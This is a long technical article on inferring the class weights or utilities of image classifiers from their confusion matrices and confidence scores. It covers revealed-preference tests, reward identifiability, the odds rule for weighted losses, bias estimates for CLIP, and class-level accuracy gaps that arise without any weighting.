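(u_1 + u_2 + …)² = (u_1² + u_2² + …) + 2(u_1 u_2 + u_1 u_3 + …).

When the sum of squares is fixed, minimising the sum means making the products small, which happens when some utilities are large and others are close to zero. Suppose the squares of ten utilities add up to 1. If the utilities are equal, each is 0.316 and they add up to 3.16, the largest sum possible. If one class has all the utility, the sum is 1. The rule therefore selects equal utilities only if no other utilities pass the test.

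For cats and dogs in the matrix above, equal utilities give a sum of 1.41. A three-to-one ratio in favour of dogs gives 1.26, and a seven-to-one ratio in favour of cats gives 1.13. The rule selects the seven-to-one ratio, which is the most extreme ratio consistent with the data.

Of the pictures the agent labels "dog", 70 are dogs with a utility of 1 and 10 are cats with a utility of 7. Both labels therefore have the same expected utility at that ratio, and a slightly higher utility for cats would change the label to "cat". The rule always selects a ratio at the edge of the permitted range, because minimising the sum for a fixed sum of squares selects the same ratios as maximising the sum of squares for a fixed sum, and a sum of squares is largest at a corner of the permitted region. With ten classes, each such corner has at least nine ties like the one between "dog" and "cat".

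Pattanayak and colleagues also compute utilities with a different rule, which selects the table that satisfies the inequalities by the widest margin. This rule gives a ratio of nine to seven in favour of cats when applied to the no-improving-switches condition for cats and dogs, with the sum of squares fixed. From the same matrix, an analyst could therefore report that cats matter seven times as much as dogs or that they matter 29% more, depending on the rule.

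The sparsest table can even reverse the order of the classes by accident. For a network with 99% accuracy on both animals, a ratio of 99 to 1 favouring cats gives the same sum as 99 to 1 favouring dogs. Neither the data nor the rule decides between them, so the result depends on how the software searches. In the original matrix, the two ends of the range have different sums, but a search that starts near the dog end can still stop there because every small step into the permitted range raises the sum.

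One published result is that a group of networks gave trucks about a hundred times the priority of ships. A ratio that large can pass the test only if ships outnumber trucks by at least a hundred to one among the pictures labelled "ship", so the network must very rarely have labelled trucks as ships. When that mistake is rare, the test allows a large ratio, and the selection rule is designed to choose as large a ratio as the test allows. The published ratio is therefore compatible with a strong priority for trucks, but does not show that there was one.

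### Known costs and varied incentives

An analyst could narrow the range by measuring the cost of information instead of estimating it. Suppose that A and B have the same utilities and the same sensitivity to cost. A's information is optimal for A only if it costs at most V(A) − V(B) more than B's, and B's is optimal for B only if A's costs at least that much more. The difference in cost must therefore equal the difference in expected utility, which is 0.15 × u(cat) + 0.05 × u(dog). A third network that labels 80% of cats and 90% of dogs correctly would add a second equation, since its information must cost 0.10 × u(cat) + 0.15 × u(dog) more than B's.

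Two equations are enough to find the two utilities. If the measured differences are 0.20 and 0.25, both utilities are 1. With ten classes, eleven networks would be enough if their accuracies varied in enough different ways. The measurements would have to be accurate, though. If the second difference were 0.27 instead of 0.25, the utilities would be 0.94 for cats and 1.17 for dogs, so an 8% error in one difference would make the utility for dogs 24% higher than the utility for cats.

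How far the test narrows the ranking also depends heavily on the assumption that all the networks are equally sensitive to cost. If each has its own sensitivity, as in the shared-utility version, and the costs are known, the test requires only that expected utility rise with the cost of information, with diminishing returns, and many rankings could satisfy that.

Varying the incentives can reveal more. In the economic experiments behind the method, the researcher sets the rewards and observes how people respond. Suppose an agent believes there is a 75% chance that a picture shows a cat and a 25% chance that it shows a dog, and the reward for labelling dogs correctly is multiplied by m. The agent switches its answer to "dog" once 0.25 × m × u(dog) exceeds 0.75 × u(cat), where u is the original utility of labelling that animal correctly. If it switches when m passes 3, the two utilities were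 equal, whereas a switch only when m passes 21 means that u(cat) was seven times u(dog).

An offer of this kind can't change how a trained network classifies images, because the network's parameters are fixed. Pattanayak and colleagues compared networks that differed in training time, the size of the training steps, or the amount of noise in the training images, none of which changes the value of a correct label.

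Testing one network on different mixtures of pictures does not give an analyst the needed variation. With nine dogs for every cat, the permitted range of u(cat)/u(dog) for our cat-and-dog network is 3 to 63. With nine cats for every dog, it is 0.04 to 0.78. No ratio lies in both ranges, so no utility function fits both tests. The ranges conflict because the network labels each picture as before, whereas an agent that knew the mixture had changed would label some pictures differently. This counts against modelling the network as an agent that takes class frequencies into account.

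### The same problem in inferring rewards

A closely related problem arises in reinforcement learning, where programs learn to act over a series of steps to collect numerical rewards. When a suitable reward function is hard to write down, researchers may try to infer one from an expert's behaviour. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that several reward functions often fit equally well, even with unlimited data. It catalogues the changes to a reward function that leave various kinds of data unchanged.

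One of these changes, potential shaping, assigns a number to each state. When the agent moves between states, it subtracts the number for the old state and adds the number for the new one, slightly discounted. This changes individual rewards but not which behaviour is best. A classifier makes a single choice and then stops, so shaping only subtracts a constant for each true class. This is why a correctly labelled cat could have ten times the utility of a correctly labelled dog, even though the agent gained equally from getting either right.

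Skalse and colleagues argue that such ambiguity is harmless if all the reward functions that fit the data lead to the same result in the intended application. Any utility function that passes will do for an analyst who only wants a compact description of a confusion matrix. The ambiguity matters to someone who wants to know which label an agent with the inferred utilities would choose in a new population. For example, two utility functions that passed on the balanced test set lead to different choices when there are nine dogs for every cat. Equal utilities favour changing all our network's "cat" labels to "dog", but if cats matter seven times as much, it is better to keep the "cat" labels.

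Earlier work by Amin and colleagues and by Cao and colleagues found that observing an agent in several tasks reduces the ambiguity. This supports varying the incentives when the agent adapts its behaviour to each task. An analyst can learn much less this way from a fixed classifier, because it does not adapt.

All the bounds so far also assume that the network is rational, meaning that its choices are the best ones given correct beliefs. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examined what we can infer without this assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a planner, the rule that turns rewards into behaviour. Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. This is true because a planner can ignore the rewards and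 always produce the observed behaviour.

Mistaken beliefs create the same difficulty for a classifier. An agent compares the probability of a cat times u(cat) with the probability of a dog times u(dog). If it values both animals equally but overestimates the odds of a cat by a factor of two, it chooses the same labels as an agent with correct beliefs that values cats twice as much as dogs. If beliefs can be wrong by any factor, the labels are therefore consistent with any ratio of utilities. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that observing an agent in more environments doesn't necessarily remove this kind of ambiguity.

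Armstrong and Mindermann's work undermines the idea that we should believe an account of someone's preferences because it is short. They measured the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and they argue that some of the simplest explanations of human behaviour are absurd. One gives the person no preferences at all, together with a planner that reproduces whatever the person does. Another, about as simple as a sensible explanation, reverses all the person's preferences and has the planner seek the worst outcome. Simplicity is also part of the appeal of searching for the sparsest table, but a table with few non-zero utilities is simple in another sense, so their theorems don't apply to it directly.

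They conclude that an observer has to add assumptions about the reward function or the planner that behaviour alone cannot supply. For a classifier, two such assumptions are that a wrong label has no value and that the agent's beliefs match the true frequencies. An analyst can examine the second by checking the calibration of the confidence scores. Skalse and colleagues show that data calculated from other data is at least as ambiguous as its source. The program calculates its labels from the scores, so the labels can never narrow the range of utilities further than the scores do.

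## Reading class weights from confidence scores

A network's confidence scores contain information that its labels leave out. Caplin and colleagues relate these scores to the network's class weights. They too treat the network as an imperfectly informed agent, but theirs chooses scores to minimise its expected loss. When the loss gives one class more weight, the best scores differ from the agent's posterior probabilities in a predictable way.

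*Modeling Machine Learning* (Caplin, Martin and Marx, 2025) starts from the loss function, which engineers write and can change, whereas Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy start from a utility function that nobody can observe. Its basic test, loss calibration, is the no-improving-switches condition applied to scores instead of labels. A classifier passes if the loss would not fall when all the pictures that received one score, such as 0.3, were given another, such as 0.4.

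### The odds rule

Suppose a group of X-rays look the same to a network, and a fraction q of them show pneumonia. The loss gives pneumonia a weight of w_1 and its absence a weight of w_0. If the network gives all these X-rays a pneumonia score of p, their average loss is

−q w_1 log p − (1 − q) w_0 log(1 − p).

Raising p slightly lowers the first term at the rate q w_1 / p and raises the second at the rate (1 − q) w_0 / (1 − p). The loss is smallest where the two rates are equal, which gives

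p / (1 − p) = (w_1 / w_0) × q / (1 − q).

Odds are a probability divided by one minus that probability, so a probability of 0.75 has odds of 3. The odds computed from the score equal the weight ratio times the true odds. Caplin and colleagues prove this for every loss that, without weights, is smallest when the score equals the true probability. Cross-entropy and squared error both have this property.

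If an X-ray has a 2% chance of showing pneumonia, the true odds are 2/98, or 0.0204. With weights of 99 to 1 in favor of pneumonia, the weighted odds are 99 × 0.0204 = 2.02, which corresponds to a score of 0.67. The program outputs "pneumonia" when the score passes 0.5, where the weighted odds are 1. The true odds at that point are 1/99, so the label changes at a 1% chance of pneumonia. The table gives the ideal score for other probabilities and weights.

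| True chance of pneumonia | Weights 1 to 1 | Weights 9 to 1 | Weights 99 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.009 | 0.09 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.67 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 |

With more than two classes, the ideal score for class y is

p_y = w_y q_y / (w_1 q_1 + w_2 q_2 + … + w_n q_n),

where q_y is the true probability of the class. Suppose a picture has probabilities of 0.665 for cat, 0.245 for dog and 0.090 for frog, and the loss gives cats a weight of 3. The scores become 0.856, 0.105 and 0.039. The dog score is still 2.7 times the frog score, because the weight on cats does not affect how the other two compare.

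The product w_y q_y is also the expected utility of label y for an agent that values a correct label for class y at w_y and a wrong label at zero. This agent would choose the label with the highest score. In this ideal case, measuring the class weights therefore also measures the utilities that Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy tried to infer. Autor and colleagues extend the result to losses that give partial credit for wrong labels. The ideal score of each label is then its expected utility divided by the sum of all labels' expected utilities.

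### Chest X-rays with different weights

Caplin and colleagues tested the rule on 112,120 frontal chest X-rays, of which about 1,400 (1.27%) were labeled "pneumonia". They scaled the two class weights to add up to 1 and set the pneumonia weight to 0.5, 0.9 and 0.99, making its ratio to the other weight 1, 9 and 99.

For each weight, Caplin and colleagues trained 400 networks of 121 layers on different parts of the data. They gave each X-ray the average score from 80 networks that had not trained on it. Then they sorted the X-rays by score into ten groups of equal size and plotted the share of X-rays with pneumonia in each group against the group's average score. This plot is a calibration curve, and its points lie on the diagonal if the scores are calibrated.

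With equal weights, the points lay close to the diagonal. With a weight of 0.9, the scores were well above the observed rates of pneumonia, and with 0.99 they were higher still. In both cases the points followed the curve that the odds rule predicts. Dividing the odds in each score by the known weight ratio brought the points back to the diagonal. The 2025 article reports the same pattern, including at a weight of 0.7, and describes scores from a network trained with a weight of 0.99 as extremely misleading estimates of the chance of pneumonia.

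The evidence for this close fit is visual. Both axes are logarithmic, so an error of 0.1 in a point's height, which is easy to overlook, is a 26% error in the rate. The ten groups average about 140 pneumonia cases, and those with the lowest scores must contain far fewer, so their rates are uncertain. The experiment still strongly supports the general shape of the rule, because the predicted scores differ so much between weights. For an X-ray with a 1% chance of pneumonia, the ideal score rises from 0.01 to 0.5.

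### Running the rule backwards

Caplin and colleagues knew the weights and recovered the probabilities. Someone who has labelled pictures but doesn't know the weights can do the reverse. The share of pneumonia among the X-rays with a given score estimates q, and the weight ratio follows:

w_1 / w_0 = [p / (1 − p)] / [q / (1 − q)].

Suppose a hospital runs a vendor's program on its own labelled X-rays. The program gives 10,000 of them a score of about 0.67, and 200 of these show pneumonia. A score of 0.67 corresponds to odds of 2.03, and the observed odds are 0.0204, so the ratio is about 99. With only 200 cases, chance could easily produce any estimate between about 86 and 114.

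Confidence scores reveal the class weights much more precisely than labels do. The earlier network, which could tell only catlike animals from doglike ones, was trained with a loss that counted dogs twice. It gives catlike pictures a cat score of 0.6, although 75% of them show cats. The odds in the score are 1.5 and the true odds are 3, so cats had half the weight of dogs. Doglike pictures get a dog score of 0.933, or odds of 14, while the true odds are 7, so dogs again have twice the weight of cats. From the same network's labels, an analyst could conclude only that dogs have between one-seventh and three times the weight of cats.

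Confidence scores narrow the range of possible class weights more than labels do because each score has many more alternatives. A label only has to be better than a few other labels, which is the case under many utilities, while a score of 0.67 has to be better than every other number between 0 and 1. If the weight ratio in the pneumonia example were 90, a score of 0.65 would give a lower loss than 0.67 for X-rays with a 2% chance of pneumonia. The same reasoning rules out every ratio except the true one.

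With ten classes, the analyst looks for ten weights such that dividing each class's score by its weight, then rescaling the results to add up to 1, gives calibrated scores. Doubling all the weights doesn't change the rescaled scores, so the data determine nine ratios between the weights, which are enough to rank all ten classes.

Autor and colleagues propose estimating a model's behavioural objective from its scores and the true classes in this way, but they do not carry it out. Nobody appears to have published a case of recovering undisclosed loss weights from a trained network. The calibration curves for the chest X-rays suggest that the method could work on that data, because points near the curve predicted for a ratio of 9 would give an estimate near 9.

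### Overconfidence and other distortions

The analyst needs labelled pictures and the scores themselves, and also has to know that nothing else has distorted the scores. Taking logarithms makes it easier to see which distortions the data can reveal:

log-odds of the score = log-odds of the true probability + log(w_1 / w_0).

A class weight shifts the log-odds of every score by the same amount. For weights of 99 to 1, the shift is log 99, or about 4.6. Overconfidence multiplies the log-odds instead, which pushes scores towards 0 and 1.

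Suppose a network trained with equal weights is so overconfident that it doubles all log-odds. X-rays with a 2% chance of pneumonia then get a score of about 0.0004. An analyst who looked only at these X-rays would conclude that pneumonia had 1/49 the weight of its absence in the loss. X-rays with a 90% chance of pneumonia get a score of 0.988, which would suggest that pneumonia had nine times the weight of its absence. A class weight alone can't explain both scores. If we plot the log-odds of the scores against the log-odds of the observed rates, a class weight moves the line up or down, while overconfidence makes it steeper.

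Fitting both a slope and a shift separates the two effects, but it may not determine the weight. Suppose the slope is 2 and the shift is log 9. If the network exaggerated only the evidence from the picture, the weight ratio was 9. If it exaggerated both the evidence and the effect of the weight, the ratio was 3, because doubling log 3 gives log 9. Both explanations produce the same scores, and pneumonia has the larger weight in both, so we can infer which class had the larger weight but not how much larger it was.

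Caplin and colleagues cite earlier findings that networks of the type used in the chest X-ray experiment tend to be overconfident, and that larger ones are more so. They think this problem did not appear in their results probably because they averaged the scores of many networks. A hospital that buys a single network does not benefit from this averaging. However, Caplin and colleagues also cite a comparison of 180 image classifiers in which the most accurate recent designs were well calibrated.

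Checking the slope won't detect a distortion that is itself a constant shift. If a vendor adds a fixed amount to the raw score for pneumonia after training, an analyst will mistake that amount for a class weight. Weights can also change which features a network learns, but the odds rule applies only to how the network turns those features into scores.

### Weights and class frequencies

A change in the frequency of a class during training produces a constant shift too. Bayes' rule says that the true odds of pneumonia equal its odds in the population times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often an X-ray like this one occurs among patients with pneumonia than among the rest. Writing f_1 and f_0 for the shares of X-rays with and without pneumonia in the training set, the odds rule becomes

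odds in the score = (w_1 / w_0) × (f_1 / f_0) × likelihood ratio.

The ideal scores depend on each class's weight and frequency only through their product. Suppose a training set has 127 X-rays with pneumonia and 9,873 without. An engineer can give pneumonia a weight of 99, or include each X-ray with pneumonia 99 times, which raises pneumonia's share of the training set to 56%. Both methods lead to the same ideal scores. Elkan's 2001 paper on cost-sensitive learning gave formulas for both adjustments. Caplin and colleagues caution that the two methods can still affect training differently, so one may produce a calibrated model when the other does not.

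When the test pictures come from the same population as the training pictures, as they did in the chest X-ray experiment, the class frequencies cancel and the analyst recovers the weight ratio alone. Otherwise, the analyst recovers the weight ratio multiplied by the odds of pneumonia in the training set and divided by its odds in the test set.

Suppose 2% of a hospital's X-rays show pneumonia, and running the rule backwards gives a ratio of 9. The vendor may have used a weight of 9 and a training set with 2% pneumonia, no weights and a training set with 15.5%, or a weight of 99 and a training set with 0.19%. All three produce the same scores, so the hospital would have to ask the vendor how common pneumonia was in the training data.

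Even if a class weight is recovered correctly, it isn't enough to determine why someone chose it. If 2% of the training pictures show pneumonia, an engineer might give pneumonia a weight of 49 to make the two classes contribute equally to the loss, or because a missed case seems 49 times worse than a false alarm.

The class frequencies in a balanced dataset like CIFAR-10 are known. But many newer models learn from images and text collected across the web, and outsiders cannot count how often each class occurred. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate the resulting bias towards some labels, usually to remove it.

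### Blank images

One way to estimate the class weights needs only one image and no labelled data. *CDMAD* (2024), a method for training on unbalanced data, computes the network's raw scores for an image of one solid colour. Such an image presumably contains none of the features the network learned, so any preference for one class over another should come from the network's overall bias. The method then subtracts these scores from those of real images, which has the same effect as dividing the odds by a weight ratio.

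Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue mathematically for this approach in *Learning Dynamics of Logits Debiasing for Long-Tailed Semi-Supervised Learning*. Many networks contain bias terms, which are constants they add regardless of the picture, and normalisation layers, which subtract the average from the numbers passing through them. In the simplified two-layer network that Cheng and colleagues analyse, normalisation reduces any solid-colour image to zero, leaving only the bias terms to determine the output. They argue that training makes these terms reflect the class frequencies.

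The test used a version of CIFAR-10 in which the most common class had 100 times as many images as the rarest. The scores for the blank image closely matched the class frequencies in the training data, but removing the network's bias terms eliminated the match. Since weighting a class is equivalent to changing its frequency, class weights should also affect the scores for the blank image.

The theorem proves less than the method needs. It shows only that the scores for a blank image match the class frequencies among pictures whose features are zero after normalisation. If such pictures were mostly frogs, the blank image's scores would suggest that frogs were common even if the training set were balanced. The experiment without bias terms also shows that the method depends on the network's design. A network may favour common classes without encoding that preference in its bias terms, in which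 case equal scores for a blank image would not show that it treats the classes equally.

### Estimates for CLIP

Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2023), in *Generalized Logit Adjustment*, come closest to applying the odds rule in reverse. They study CLIP, a model trained on pictures and captions from the web. CLIP classifies a picture by comparing it with short texts such as "a photo of a cat", so users can supply any list of classes. Zhu and colleagues estimate how common each class was in CLIP's training data, using only CLIP's scores on a separate set of labelled pictures.

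One of their methods averages the scores over all pictures of each true class. Suppose our cat-and-dog network had trained on three cats for every dog, with equal weights. Its cat score would be 0.9 for catlike pictures and 0.3 for doglike ones. Since 90% of cats and 30% of dogs look catlike, the average cat score is 0.84 for cats and 0.48 for dogs. If q is the share of cats in the training set, the average cat score over that set is 0.84q + 0.48(1 − q). For a calibrated network, this average must equal q itself:

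q = 0.84q + 0.48(1 − q).

The solution is q = 0.75, the correct share. With many classes, the same requirement gives a system of equations, which Zhu and colleagues solve by repeated multiplication. A network trained on equal numbers of cats and dogs, with a weight of 3 on cats, would have the same ideal scores, so the method would again return 0.75.

A simpler approach is to average the cat scores over a balanced test set, which gives (0.84 + 0.48)/2 = 0.66. This underestimates the share of cats in the training set because the test set has a larger share of dogs. Zhu and colleagues prove that the simple average is generally wrong in this way.

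Their other method is to find the class shares that give the fewest errors when the program divides each score by the share of its class. For the cat-and-dog network, any ratio of cats to dogs between 0.43 and 9 produces the same labels and so the same number of errors. Real networks give more varied scores, which narrows this range, but counting errors still discards much of the information in the scores. Zhu and colleagues found that averaging works better than counting errors when only a few labelled pictures are available.

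They tested both methods on networks trained with known class shares. For each test, they picked two CIFAR-10 classes at random and removed training pictures to set one class's share between 0.1 and 0.9. Both methods estimated the true shares closely from the test pictures alone, while the simple average was far off. This is good evidence that labelled scores can reveal a network's unknown lean toward a class. However, the test involved only two classes at a time, and it varied class frequencies rather than weights.

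Pattanayak and Krishnamurthy compile the same averages by true class for their own networks, so they could have applied this method. If those networks had calibrated scores and were trained without class weights on the balanced CIFAR-10 pictures, the method would give all ten classes the same value, whereas the published values for trucks and ships differ by a factor of about a hundred.

Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the estimates for CLIP itself with a count of its training pictures. Zhu and colleagues sorted the classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by estimated frequency. CLIP's accuracy was 78.0% on the third of classes with the highest estimates and 57.2% on the third with the lowest. This gap is weak evidence that the estimates are right, because a class that receives high scores tends to get both a high estimate and a high accuracy.

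A better sign is that the estimates work across models. Zhu and colleagues computed them from one version of CLIP and used them to correct two others, which were more accurate and had trained on the same data. Accuracy rose from 68.3% to 69.4% in one and from 75.6% to 76.4% in the other. The versions therefore share much of their bias toward certain classes. This could be because the bias came from the training data, or because all the versions confuse the same classes.

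Zhu and colleagues also point out that a class may not have a single frequency. Suppose a training set has equal numbers of dogs and cats, but most of its sketches show dogs. A model trained on it would lean towards "dog" for sketches, and an analyst who tested the model on sketches would measure that lean instead of the overall balance. The hospital's estimate has the same limitation if the vendor's X-rays came from different machines or different patients.

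Later work has tried to do without labelled pictures. *Enhancing Zero-Shot Vision Models by Label-Free Prompt Distribution Learning and Bias Correcting* (2024) rules out two earlier approaches for its purposes: Zhu and colleagues' because it requires a label for every picture, and an older one because it requires a sample of the original training data. An outside auditor still needs labels to verify an estimate, because without them there are no observed rates to compare with the scores.

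Confusion between similar classes, as well as class frequencies, can explain CLIP's lean. *Debiased Learning from Naturally Imbalanced Pseudo-Labels* (2022) reports that CLIP outputs some labels far more often than others on ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and several other datasets, and attributes most of this to such confusion. The cat-and-dog network shows how this can happen, since it outputs "cat" too often even after balanced training with equal weights. Zhu and colleagues' method correctly recovers equal shares from the network's average cat scores, 0.6875 for cats and 0.3125 for dogs. But the method can separate confusion from frequency only if the scores are calibrated for the training data. This is harder to assume for CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions rather than to estimate probabilities for a fixed list of classes.

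## Class differences that arise without class weights

Networks confuse similar classes even when their training treated every class alike. Higher accuracy on one class, or a label that is output too often, therefore does not prove that training made that class count for more. The cat-and-dog network developed such differences without class weights, and they can be large in networks trained on real photographs.

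### Accuracy gaps on balanced data

In *Classes Are Not Equal*, Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy for each class on ImageNet, whose 1.2 million training pictures are spread almost evenly over 1,000 classes. ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 50 layers, recognised every ostrich in the test set but only 16% of the pictures in the class "screen". For both ImageNet and CIFAR-100, a 100-class relative of CIFAR-10, Cui and colleagues ranked the classes by the accuracy of a reference network and divided them into thirds. ViT-B is a vision transformer, which has a different design from ResNet-50.

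| Network and dataset | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third | Best class | Worst class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 93.1% | 81.1% | 59.4% | 100% | 16% |
| ViT-B, ImageNet | 95.4% | 86.6% | 68.9% | 100% | 20% |
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 81.4% | 68.5% | 98% | 51% |

The last two columns exaggerate the differences somewhat. ImageNet has only 50 test pictures per class, so 16% means eight pictures, and the worst of 1,000 classes will do badly partly by chance. Ranking the ImageNet classes by ResNet-50's own results also widens the gap between that network's top and bottom thirds. But ViT-B has a gap of 26.5 percentage points between the top and bottom thirds, even though another network's results determined the ranking.

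Small differences in class frequency can't explain these gaps either. Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2024) point out in *Understanding the Detrimental Class-level Effects of Data Augmentation* that 104 ImageNet classes have fewer training pictures than the rest. But CIFAR-100 has exactly 500 training pictures for every class, and the top and bottom thirds of its classes still differ by 21 points.

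High accuracy and over-prediction, the two supposed signs of priority, also conflict here. For each class, Cui and colleagues added up the confidence scores it received on pictures of other classes. On ImageNet, this sum tended to be larger for harder classes, so ranking classes by over-prediction would put the hard ones first, while ranking them by accuracy would put them last.

The training procedure explains why the two go together. When training has converged, the gaps between the confidence scores and the right answers cancel out, which for every class requires that

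scores on its own pictures + scores on other pictures = number of pictures in the class.

The calibrated cat-and-dog network satisfies this equation. Its cat scores add up to 68.75 on the 100 cats and 31.25 on the 100 dogs, for a total of 100. Suppose that every class has 1,000 training pictures and that the scores for "screen" add up to 400 on pictures of other things. The scores for "screen" on the 1,000 pictures of screens must then add up to 600, an average of 0.6 per picture. On unbalanced data, a common class has a larger total, so its scores can add up to a lot on pictures of other things and still be high on its own pictures.

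Cui and colleagues conclude that false positives overwhelm the learning of hard classes and so cause their low accuracy. The equation doesn't establish that the false positives cause the low accuracy, since features that fail to separate two classes would produce both. The equation also applies only to the training images.

Their other experiments do suggest that the features are responsible. If training had simply raised the final scores of some classes, the last layer's parameters should differ between classes. On a version of ImageNet with unequal class frequencies, these parameters were larger for the common classes, but on the balanced version they were about equally large for all classes. Large accuracy gaps between classes also remained when Cui and colleagues replaced the last layer with a vote among the 20 training pictures whose features were most similar to those of the test picture,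 and when they trained networks with a fixed last layer that treated all classes symmetrically.

Hard classes have more varied features. Ostriches and macaws usually appear in simple scenes, whereas "velvet" includes bags, clothes and pet outfits. ImageNet also gives each picture only one label, even when it shows objects from several classes, such as a keyboard in front of a monitor. When Cui and colleagues used newer annotations that allow several correct labels per picture, accuracy on the worst class rose from 16% to 45%. Much of the network's low measured accuracy on that class therefore came from the labels.

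Class weights changed accuracy by much less than these gaps. Cui and colleagues trained ResNet-50 with weights that favoured the hard classes. Accuracy rose from 59.4% to 61.4% on the hardest third of classes and fell from 93.1% to 91.7% on the easiest third, which still left a gap of 30 points. In ViT-B, altering the training pictures in three ways, applied to all classes alike, raised accuracy by 4.7 points on the hardest third and 1.4 points on the easiest. The comparison is rough because the two networks differ in design, but an observer looking for signs of extra weight on hard classes would have found the larger improvement in the network without class weights.

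### Training settings that favour some classes

Altering training pictures in this way is called data augmentation. A common form, random cropping, cuts out part of a picture, enlarges it to full size and keeps the original label. This gives the network more varied examples and usually raises its average accuracy.

Cropping training images improves accuracy unevenly across classes, as Balestriero, Bottou and LeCun showed in *The Effects of Regularization and Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2022). They varied the smallest crop allowed from the whole picture down to 8% of it, and trained 20 ResNet-50 networks on ImageNet for each setting. Average accuracy rose as the crops got smaller, but accuracy fell from 68% to 46% on "barn spider" and from 62% to 40% on "academic gown".

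They also tested, for each class, the hypothesis that cropping had raised accuracy, and rejected it for 4.5% of classes at 95% confidence. This is weak evidence of harm, because about 5% of classes would be rejected by chance if cropping made no difference to any class. At 99% confidence, they rejected the hypothesis for 2.6% of classes, compared with about 1% expected by chance. The corresponding figures were 0.7% for a small vision transformer and zero for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional design, so the test does not show harm in every kind of network.

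Weight decay shrinks all the network's parameters slightly during training. Despite its name, it has nothing to do with class weights, and unlike cropping, it does not depend on what the pictures show. Balestriero and colleagues found that it also helped some classes and harmed others, as did dropout, which switches off randomly chosen parts of the network during training.

They suggest that a small crop of a picture may no longer show the labelled object. When they gave cropped pictures to six trained networks, some classes remained recognisable from 8% of the picture, while others became harder to recognise once about half of it was gone. Cropping can therefore unbalance a balanced dataset during training by leaving some classes with fewer pictures that still contain the object.

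Balestriero and colleagues stopped cropping the pictures of the harmed classes, but accuracy on those classes fell as before, which suggests that the explanation above is incomplete. Kirichenko and colleagues explain the result with the example of cars and wheels. A small crop of a car may show only a wheel but still have the label "car", so the network learns to output "car" for pictures of wheels. Cropping the cars therefore lowers accuracy on "wheel", even when the pictures of wheels are left uncropped.

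To test this explanation, they reduced cropping for the 50 classes whose false positives had increased most. Accuracy on the 50 most harmed classes rose from 53.9% to 56.3%, and average accuracy over all classes fell by only 0.1 points. Milder cropping for every class would have raised accuracy on the harmed classes to 59.1%, so the targeted change recovered a little under half of the loss. When they instead stopped cropping the harmed classes themselves, as Balestriero and colleagues had done, accuracy on these classes dropped to 43.0%. These results support the explanation, but other causes may also contribute.

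Some of the reported harm reflects how answers were scored rather than a loss of ability. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the 50 classes whose accuracy fell most lost about 5 points on average under the original labels, but only about 1 point when any correct label was accepted. By the second measure, accuracy on "barn spider" was highest with the strongest cropping.

ImageNet also has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses", which are practically indistinguishable. Stronger cropping made the network output "sunglasses" more often for pictures from both classes. The crop setting caused this shift, so the shift is not evidence that "sunglasses" had a higher priority than "sunglass".

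Some of the confusions are less harmless. Kirichenko and colleagues attribute about 16% of the confusions in the most affected classes to ambiguous classes and 21% to objects that often appear together. Another 53% involve related objects, such as frying pans and woks, and 10% involve unrelated ones, such as bath towels and pillows. They also found that other kinds of augmentation increase confusion between related classes. *The Effects of Mixed Sample Data Augmentation are Class Dependent* (2023) examines methods that combine several pictures into one.

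These effects can persist when someone reuses a network. Balestriero and colleagues trained networks on ImageNet, froze their features, and trained a new last layer on animal and plant photographs. For one species, accuracy fell from 70% to 30% if the original training had used random crops. Checking the second stage of training for class weights would not explain the drop.

### Networks that favour a class before training

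A network can favour a class before it is trained. Francazi, Lucchi and Baity-Jesi (2023), in *Initial Guessing Bias*, gave CIFAR-10 pictures of cats and dogs to small convolutional networks with random parameters. One design usually labelled about half of the pictures "dog", but another usually gave nearly all of them the same label, which was "dog" for some sets of random parameters and "cat" for others.

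The second design used ReLU, a common step that replaces negative numbers with zero. After this step, the numbers inside the network are positive on average, whatever the picture shows. The next layer multiplies them by random parameters and adds up the results, which gives the raw score of each class its own random average. Suppose that over all the pictures, the dog score averages 0.8, the cat score averages 0.3, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of 0.2. If the differences follow a bell curve, the dog score is higher for more than 99% of the pictures.

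The first design used a function called tanh, which produces negative numbers as readily as positive ones, so these averages stay close to zero. It also averaged neighbouring numbers, while the second design increased the bias by keeping only the largest of them. Adding layers strengthens an existing bias but doesn't create one. Francazi and colleagues proved these results for very wide networks of a simple type with random inputs, and found the same bias in larger convolutional networks and vision transformers with real pictures.

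Training has to remove most of this bias before the network can become accurate. On a balanced dataset with N classes,

accuracy ≤ 1 − (share of the most frequent label − 1/N).

If a network labels 80% of the cats and dogs "dog", its accuracy is at most 70%. A network with ten classes and 95% accuracy can't output any label for more than 15% of the pictures. In Francazi and colleagues' experiments, a stronger initial bias took longer to disappear. The bias is therefore most likely to affect networks with little training. These might include the least trained networks that Pattanayak and colleagues tested, although ten training passes may have been enough to remove it.

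Because the direction of this bias is random, an engineer can check for it by training the network again with different random parameters. If the bias switches from dogs to cats, it cannot come from a class weight. This check would not detect the effects that Cui and colleagues describe, because the same classes tend to be hard for networks of different designs.

### Skill and preference among radiologists

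Economists face the same problem when they study people. Two radiologists may diagnose pneumonia at different rates because one worries more about missing a case or because one is better at reading X-rays. *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill* (Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, 2022) starts from the premise that standard methods attribute such differences entirely to preferences.

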